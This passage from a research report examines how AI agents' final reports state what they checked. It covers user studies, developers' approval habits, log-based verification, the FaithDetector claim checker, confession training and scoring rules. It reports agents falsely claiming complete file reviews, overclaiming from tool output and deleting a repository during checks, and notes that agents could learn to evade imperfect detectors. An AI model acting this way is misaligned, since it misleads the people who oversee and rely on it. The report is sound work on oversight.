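The last column is an estimate based on each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues did confirm that the explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with an explanation accepted almost everything, including about 98% of the right answers. People with the three paragraphs caught twice as many errors but also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article.

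The experiment may exaggerate the danger of a second AI's opinion. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. A second AI told to look for errors might have helped people more. However, an agent's final report is more like those justifications, because the agent is explaining its own work.

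### Stated doubts and known weak spots

An AI can also put its doubt into words. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not certain", led people to trust an AI less and answer more accurately. But users can't tell from a hedge alone what to check. The "should" in the plugin report, for example, didn't show the user that startup was untested.

More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where an AI system tended to fail. In three areas, these people were better at detecting errors and deciding when to rely on the system. Of the experiments in the review, this one comes closest to testing a scope statement, though people learned about the system's usual weaknesses rather than what it had left unchecked on a particular job.

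A study by Kaate and colleagues is similar to a disclosed gap in another way. It used an AI-generated persona, a simulated customer for product research, that made up an answer to a question it had no data for. Blanchard and colleagues list explicit statements of missing data among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, and "I have no access to the delivery firm's systems" is such a statement. The reviewers doubt that an organisation's chatbot would volunteer one, and the agents that hid their incomplete file reviews give some reason to share that doubt.

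Most of the experiments in the review measured only whether people relied on the answer, not whether they became sceptical or tried to check it. If a warning has no effect, researchers therefore can't tell whether people overlooked it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error, and each failure would need a different remedy.

### Who decides to check

A reader's habits may matter more than the wording of a stated limit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

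Many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they held before the experiment, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did. A sentence about the delivery firm might therefore change nothing for a manager who never checks, or for one who always checks and might have called the firm anyway.

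Some people fall between these extremes, and a scope statement could influence them. Yazan and colleagues varied whether the chatbot was correct and how friendly it sounded, but did not test whether stating a limit would prompt people to check. They found that when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it sounded warm than if it sounded neutral, so an agent that discloses a gap in a cheerful, reassuring message may weaken its warning.

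In this experiment, participants who asked another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Researchers therefore can't treat every attempt to check as successful. The result doesn't show that people should always ask a second chatbot, because those who did may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

### How developers check their agents

Developers who use agents at work have more reason to be careful than people in a short online experiment, and they usually have better records to check. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared an agent's summary with its stated reasoning or treated its plan as an accurate record of what it had done. One described skimming the summary and seeing that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

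Checking an agent's report against its plan only compares one statement by the agent with another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departs from its plan, the more closely its report tends to resemble that plan. This makes the check especially risky, because a developer could feel most reassured when the agent has departed furthest from the plan.

Participants also tended to trust agents when working in an unfamiliar field, where they would have the most trouble spotting a gap themselves. Other shortcuts made more sense. For example, several participants gave agents more freedom on prototypes because mistakes there would do less harm.

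Agents also ask for approval during a job, for example before running a command or opening a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

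Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This small difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for reading the agent's requests for approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

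Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey suggests that knowing agents can cause harm isn't enough to make people read the next request closely, which is also the weakness of general warnings. It can't show that awareness made anyone careless.

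Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, access to sensitive data or changes to production settings. They may simply be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something concrete to check. Only 20% of all the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had trouble checking a report against a record of what the agent did.

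These answers are developers' own reports of their behaviour, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and rushed responses. Approval rates can also make oversight look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have stopped reading routine requests so they could watch for signs of trouble.

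In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A limit stated before the agent acts can prevent harm, but the manager in the database example learns about the delivery firm only after the agent has changed the live table.

### When the reader is another AI

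The first reader of a report is sometimes another AI. A subagent reports to the agent that started it, and a manager may ask an assistant to summarise a long message. If the summary leaves out the sentence about the delivery firm, the manager cannot act on it.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested how agents interpret the text that tools return. For example, if a search returns 20 documents without establishing how many the archive contains, an agent can accurately report that "the search returned 20", but it overclaims if it gives 20 as the archive's total. When the tool's wording was misleading, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of their answers, depending on the type of error. Clear wording cut the rate to 8% for errors about scope, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty.

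Agents usually respected a limit when the text in front of them made it clear. But clear wording hardly helped them report where an identifier came from. In 94% of answers, they still made mistakes such as presenting a document's number as a scan's number, even when the tool had labelled it as a document. They also dropped qualifications from estimates, and clear wording did not always prevent this when one estimate depended on another. For example, if a subagent estimates that 5% of 40,000 phone numbers are foreign, the main agent might tell the user that the change affects 2,000 foreign numbers without mentioning that this is also an estimate.

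Small losses add up if a report passes through several AIs. If each one preserves a qualification 92% of the time, the qualification survives three handoffs in 78% of cases, and if each preserves it 80% of the time, it survives in 51%. These figures use error rates from one test of tool output, which shouldn't be expected to hold for every report. But they show why a company can't assume that when a subagent discloses a gap, the person who could close it will learn of it.

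The main agent may also make a claim sound more certain than it did in the original report, especially if it relays subagents' claims without verifying them, which Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 can do. If a subagent writes "The export finished on this morning's copy", the main agent could shorten it to "The export works", and the user would not know that the live export was untested.

An AI that reads only the final report can't find out what the report left out, which is one reason Smyth and colleagues don't consider the report a reliable proxy for what the agent did. A confident tone may sway even an AI that sees the whole trajectory, as it did Advani's judges.

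### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave two groups the same work by an agent and added a scope statement for only one of them, and Yang and colleagues did not test their proposed format this way either. Any claim that scope statements help users is therefore inferred from experiments with chatbots, where the user's task is different. Participants in those experiments could often check an answer in a minute or two, whereas the manager in the database example has to phone another company, and if she doesn't, that company's customers bear the consequences.

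*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides the closest evidence from agents. Its interface made users faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. A scope statement might have the same result if it made users feel better informed without changing what they did.

To test this, researchers could show people the phone-number migration with one of three reports: a blanket assurance, the same assurance with a general disclaimer, or the scope-qualified version. They would first measure how many people decide to contact the delivery firm. With about 100 people in each group, as in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%.

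They would also need to include trivial gaps, such as an old test page that nobody uses. If people investigated the test page as often as the delivery firm, the report would have made them more cautious without helping them choose what to check. Each participant should handle many jobs in which most gaps turn out to be harmless, because one job can't show whether people still read the qualifications after the twentieth report.

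## How can scope statements be made accurate and specific?

The easiest way to get a scope statement is to ask the agent for one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both companies' documents touch on how a model should account for its work.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section, "Control and communicate side effects", that neither developers nor users can override. It tells the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer steps it can undo itself. Before an irreversible step, the model should try to limit potential damage, perhaps by making a backup, doing a dry run, or documenting "executed actions clearly" along with a way to reverse them. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers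 to archive them instead and to show a list before unsubscribing from anything.

Another section, on authorised scope, recommends a semi-structured record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit the limits. Neither section describes a similar record for checked scope. An agent could document migration 14 and explain how to reverse it without mentioning the delivery firm, because a list of actions doesn't show which consequences the agent looked for.

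OpenAI has since revised the document. In December 2025, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced new principles for users under 18.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to asking for a scope statement. Its standards for professional conduct include honesty about what the model did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Under the constitution, passing off a watered-down result as the full one is also dishonest. But the constitution leaves the form of the report to the model.

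Models don't reliably meet these standards. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Both companies' models were misleading in most of the file reviews they left incomplete, even though the prompt asked how they had scoped the work.

An instruction also has only a limited effect on whether an agent checks its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models and two benchmarks. A short instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a user's request, raised the share of tasks solved by 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 on the other. The same instruction in the user's message raised it by 1.2 points on the first and lowered it by 1.1 on the second. A separate AI critic that examined the work and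 sent back its findings did better, with gains of 5.9 to 9.5 points on the first benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on the second, depending on the design, and added at most 25% to the cost.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognised check before the next edit. These figures measure the quality of the agents' work rather than their reporting, but they matter here because an honest agent that has checked little will have little to put in its scope statement.

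Extra checking can also do harm. In one run, the instruction to verify led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository so it could run another test. This removed a component the deployment needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Side effects of the checks therefore belong in the report too.

### Building the statement from records

A program can write part of the scope statement from the trajectory, which leaves less for the agent to misremember or invent. For a review of a known set of files, it would take five steps:

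1. Fix the inventory before the work starts. The program lists every file along with a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change.
2. Extract what the tools showed the agent. The program collects the text that each tool returned and matches it to the files. It can't rely on the commands alone, because an agent might request a file of 3,000 lines and receive the first 200.
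3. Compute the difference between the inventory and the files that reached the agent.
4. Attach evidence to each claim, such as the command, its output and the version it ran on.
5. List the remainder by name, with the reason if the record shows one, such as a refused login.

For an invented folder of 100 files, the result might read:

> The agent received the full text of 70 files, part of the text of 18, and none of the text of the other 12. Nobody requested 11 of those 12, and the system refused access to the last one. The 30 incomplete files are listed below.

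The agent would add what needs judgement, such as which of the 30 files matter most and who might be harmed by a fault in one of them. In the payments review where Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files, the third step would have listed the 46 it never opened.

The result is only as complete as the inventory. For example, when checking a database change, a program that relied on the access list would miss marketing's monthly copy, just as the agent did.

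Records can also support statements about what an agent did not do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no log entry touched the named file. Simple rules of this kind settled 45% of the claims in their study. The rule for negative claims can fail because a script can change a file without naming it in the command. Comparing the file's digest before and after the run would be a better test.

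The log may have gaps as well. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that records sessions of the coding agent Codex through hooks, small programs that run when an action starts or finishes. Hooks may miss some kinds of action, so the system also copies the full transcript and adds an entry wherever rows are missing or have an unfamiliar form. A scope statement built from a log should include those entries. Without them, "no files changed" could mean that the agent changed nothing or that the log missed a change.

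A company may also want proof that nobody edited the log afterwards. *Soei* (2026), a design for monitoring teams of coding agents, calculates a digest for each event from the event itself and the digest before it:

digest of event n = SHA-256(digest of event n − 1, event n)

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests. If somebody later changes an event from "acknowledged" to "rejected", that event's digest and every digest after it will no longer match. The prototype could check about 126,000 events a second. But anyone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the digests, so the company has to keep the latest digest somewhere else. The digests also can't reveal an event that was never logged.

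Even a perfect log proves only that a file's text reached the model, not that the model noticed anything in it. Agents in OverclaimBench failed to report about one in six planted defects when all the relevant lines had reached them. In a long session, the harness may also have cut or summarised the text before the agent drew its conclusions. A generated statement should therefore read "the full text of 70 files reached the agent", not "the agent reviewed 70 files".

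### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The fourth step, attaching evidence to claims, is the hardest to automate because it requires deciding which record supports which sentence. LEDGER does this with a graph whose bottom layer holds the recorded messages, commands and results. An AI model groups these into units of work and phases, and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can then follow the links from a claim in the final report back to a file or a test result.

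In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. The final status listed a single passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

The bottom layer follows fixed rules, but the model can get the links above it wrong. The case studies don't measure how often that happens or whether people review work better with the graph. *Soei* gives each inferred link a confidence level and a list of the events behind it. This seems sensible, because a link from a claim to a test log could otherwise look as reliable as the log itself.

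FaithDetector, by Yang and colleagues, is a procedure for finding claims in a final report that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-6 Astra receives the report and the trajectory before it, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record. It looks for the kinds of error found in the earlier analysis of claims that agents had admitted were wrong. The baseline was the same model asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

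The main measure was macro-F1. To calculate it, start with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector catches). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector had 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall on unfaithful claims, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two F1 scores (macro-F1) was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

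Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, even though only about one in five of the 2,356 claims was unfaithful. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would be correct on about 80% of them, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%, because its F1 on unfaithful claims would be zero.

| | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | about 63 | about 42 |
| Baseline | about 195 | about 78 |

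These counts are estimates from the published percentages, which imply about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about a third as many of these as the baseline did and raised fewer false alarms.

In one case, FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the saved code used a "Load more" button. In one of its false alarms, an agent had reported that an installation command created a certain file. The file had been missing before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A stricter rule for evidence will produce more false alarms like this.

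The test may slightly overstate how well FaithDetector works. The researchers who developed its categories also labelled the claims, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. The scoring also left out claims that couldn't be settled from the records, and users will encounter many of those.

### Checking where a number came from

A program can search an agent's files for a reported number, but a match doesn't show that the number was reported correctly. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers by hand in research papers by AI agents, taken from a benchmark that keeps every file the agents produced. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 53 numbers lacked support. Of these, 47 did appear in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report a standard deviation as an average,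 or credit its own method with the baseline's result. A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Their checker adds two tests to the search. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files, then repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers that the paper doesn't contain. It certifies a number only if the words match well enough and no decoy matches as well as the real number does. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared in 24 places in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, not the result the sentence described, so the checker didn't certify it.

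Human annotators agreed that 78 of 85 numbers the checker had certified came from the right source. But on papers set aside for the final test, it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace. People traced 19 of the 31 numbers it didn't certify in those papers. "Not certified" is therefore a gap in the checking, not evidence of an error, and a tool that displayed it as a red cross would wrongly suggest errors in many honest reports.

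An AI model given the same evidence found nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the AI model to sort the rest for human review.

The method would need changes before it could check ordinary final reports. It ignores whole numbers, so it wouldn't examine "all 212 tests passed". But these reports do contain the kinds of errors it was built for. For example, one agent called production "deployed and healthy" based on an older revision's health check.

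### Formats that a program can act on

Software suppliers already exchange records with gaps marked in them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out the minimum contents of an SBOM and told authors to identify "known unknowns". A blank entry under a component could mean that it contains no other components or that nobody checked, so the author has to mark which it is. Readers should assume that the data is incomplete unless it is marked complete.

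CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has a completeness field whose values include "complete", "incomplete", "unknown" and "not specified". "Complete" means only that the author knows of no further components, so it doesn't rule out components the author never thought of. In the database example, an agent that worked from the access list should mark its list of systems that read the table as "unknown".

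A related format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), lets a supplier state whether a known security flaw affects its product. The supplier chooses one of four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". It has to give a reason for choosing "not affected", such as that the product doesn't contain the faulty code, and has to tell customers what to do if it chooses "affected". In an agent's report, "I found no problem" could mean either "not affected" or "under investigation", but VEX requires the author to specify which.

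A program can respond to such values without waiting for a person to notice a sentence. Suppose the agent tests migration 14 on a copy of the database and then writes this record before anyone changes the live table:

| Item | Status | Evidence or reason | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support application 3.2 | Checked | Log of 212 passing tests | – |
| Nightly export 1.8 | Checked | Output file, every number in the new format | – |
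| Finance spreadsheets | Open | Nobody has loaded the sample file | Finance team |
| Delivery firm | Open | The agent has no access | Manager of the delivery contract |
| List of systems that read the table | Unknown | The agent used only the access list | Database administrator |

The deployment pipeline, the software that carries changes to the live system, could then run the migration only when each item has been checked or a named person has waived it and given a reason. Even if the manager skimmed the report and missed the delivery firm, the migration would wait until somebody had checked or waived that item.

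A program should set the "checked" status from the logs, because if the agent can set it, the table is just another report from the agent. Nobody should be able to change "open" to "low risk" without new evidence or a signed waiver. The Nimrod team in effect did this with the fire hazard. The company also has to choose which items can block a change. If every old test page can stop a deployment, people will learn to sign waivers as quickly as they now approve agents' requests. The rule doesn't cover effects missing from the table, except through the last row, which makes somebody responsible for the list.

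### Training agents to admit gaps

Better records limit what an agent can get away with. Training might make it less inclined to claim too much in the first place.

According to the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. OpenAI then removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations typical of ChatGPT's real traffic, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from training on impossible tasks.

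*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes another method. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a second message in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the reward for the original answer. Admitting a shortcut in the confession therefore doesn't reduce the model's reward, whereas admitting it in the original answer might.

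OpenAI tested this on a version of GPT-5 with tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke instructions. It would have hidden almost half of them if it broke an instruction in 10% of cases, and about 9% if it did so in 50%. OpenAI also found that the model often confessed honestly before this training, which made only a modest improvement.

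A confession is a separate message that the developer requests, so the user may still receive a misleading final report. It also can't include a violation that the model hasn't noticed. But confessions show that a model may give a more accurate account of its work when nothing else depends on the answer. A harness could request a confession after each job, compare it with the final report, and ask the agent to correct any differences before the user sees either.

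In later results from OverclaimBench, where every task was possible, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on most of the reviews they did not finish. A model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early. OpenAI could test this by adding feasible but tedious tasks to the training and checking the model's reports against the logs.

### How to score a report without rewarding hedging

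Any such training needs a rule for scoring reports. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false claim costs k points and a disclosed gap earns 0. An agent that thinks a claim has probability p of being true can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from making it. This is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the agent should make the claim if it is more than 75% sure and disclose a gap otherwise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed the same kind of rule for tests of factual knowledge, with the threshold stated in each question.

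The threshold assumes that the grader catches every false claim. Suppose it catches only a share d and gives the rest 1 point as if they were true. The threshold then falls to 1 − 1/(d(1 + k)). With k = 3:

| Share of false claims caught | The agent gains by claiming if it is more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% sure |
| 87% (FaithDetector's recall) | 71% sure |
| 60% (the baseline's recall) | 58% sure |
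| 25% | 0% sure |

In the last row, the agent breaks even on a claim it knows to be false. A higher penalty can make up for a weak grader. With the baseline's recall, k would have to be about 5.7 to bring the threshold back to 75%, but this would also increase the penalty honest agents receive when the grader raises a false alarm. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, which would lower the catch rate during training.

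Even a perfect grader would reward unsupported claims if it scored only whether they were true, because most things an agent doesn't check turn out to be fine. In the invented figures used earlier, the change had an 8% chance of causing harm at the delivery firm. An agent that never looked could claim that the firm's systems work, be right 92% of the time, and expect 0.92 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.68 points. Disclosing the gap would earn it nothing. To discourage this, the grader has to check whether the record supports the claim as well as whether the claim is true. An agent that gave an unsupported assurance about the delivery firm would then lose 3 points even if every text arrived.

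That change creates the opposite temptation, to report every item as unchecked. An agent that does this scores 0 without doing any work and can't score lower, so a cautious model might settle for it. The grader should therefore score the tasks completed and the checks carried out separately from the disclosures, so that an agent with access to the finance team's spreadsheets gains by opening them. The grader should also fix the list of items in advance so that an agent can't collect points for trivial claims such as "I opened the folder".

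Yang and colleagues propose a test of whether a scoring method can tell these reports apart. The evaluator keeps the work the same and varies only the report, which is overstated, faithful or over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task and different scores for reporting. Here is how the rule with k = 3 would treat the agent that reported new tooltips in seven places, when one chart button had received only the supporting code:

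| Report | Reporting score |
|---|---|
| Overstated: "I added tooltips in all seven places." | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Faithful: "I added tooltips in six places. The chart button has only the supporting code." | 6 |
| Over-hedged: "Some tooltips may still need work." | 0 |

The faithful report correctly ranks first, but the overstated report ranks above the over-hedged one, as it would for any penalty below 6. That order may be right for tooltips, because a developer learns more from a list with one mistake than from a vague warning. It would be wrong if the seventh item were the delivery firm, so the penalty should depend on how much harm a false claim could do.

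Nobody has reported running the three-report test. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether this kind of feedback would make agents more faithful without making them do less.

### Boilerplate and shifted responsibility

Disclosing a gap might also change the behavior of the person or agent who discloses it. The best-known evidence comes from human advisers with a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group were told about this incentive.

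Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when this conflict of interest was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount their advice, or because they feel that a warning gives them permission to be less careful.

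Later studies had mixed results. In 2011, the same three researchers again found harmful effects of disclosure, in experiments that included estimates of house prices. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people could feel pressure to follow advice they trusted less, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) titled their paper *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it.

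A conflict of interest differs from an unchecked system, and there is no good reason to think that giving a warning makes an AI agent feel free to do worse work. Training could still produce similar behaviour. If disclosing a gap carries no penalty and checking takes effort, an agent may learn to disclose the gap and skip the check. The 2014 result suggests a remedy, because disclosure helped when advisers could remove the problem they would otherwise have to admit. An agent can often do that by running the missing test. A grader should therefore deduct points from the work score for a gap only if the agent could have closed it.

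A developer might also value a paragraph of limitations mainly because it shifts blame to the user. The manager who missed the sentence about the delivery firm would then be formally at fault, even if the agent could have asked her before it changed the table. Naming who can close a gap shouldn't make that person responsible for it until they have agreed. A signed waiver records that agreement, which is one advantage it has over a sentence in a report.

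Defensive writing also tends to become boilerplate, because there is little reason to remove a sentence once it has protected somebody. A model that is rewarded for disclosing gaps may likewise learn a few phrases that fit every task. A company can check whether a phrase such as "external systems may need attention" appears in most of an agent's reports. The scoring program could give credit only for gaps that name an item in the inventory and match the log. "Delivery firm: no access" would get credit because the log shows that the agent had no login there, but the stock phrase would not.
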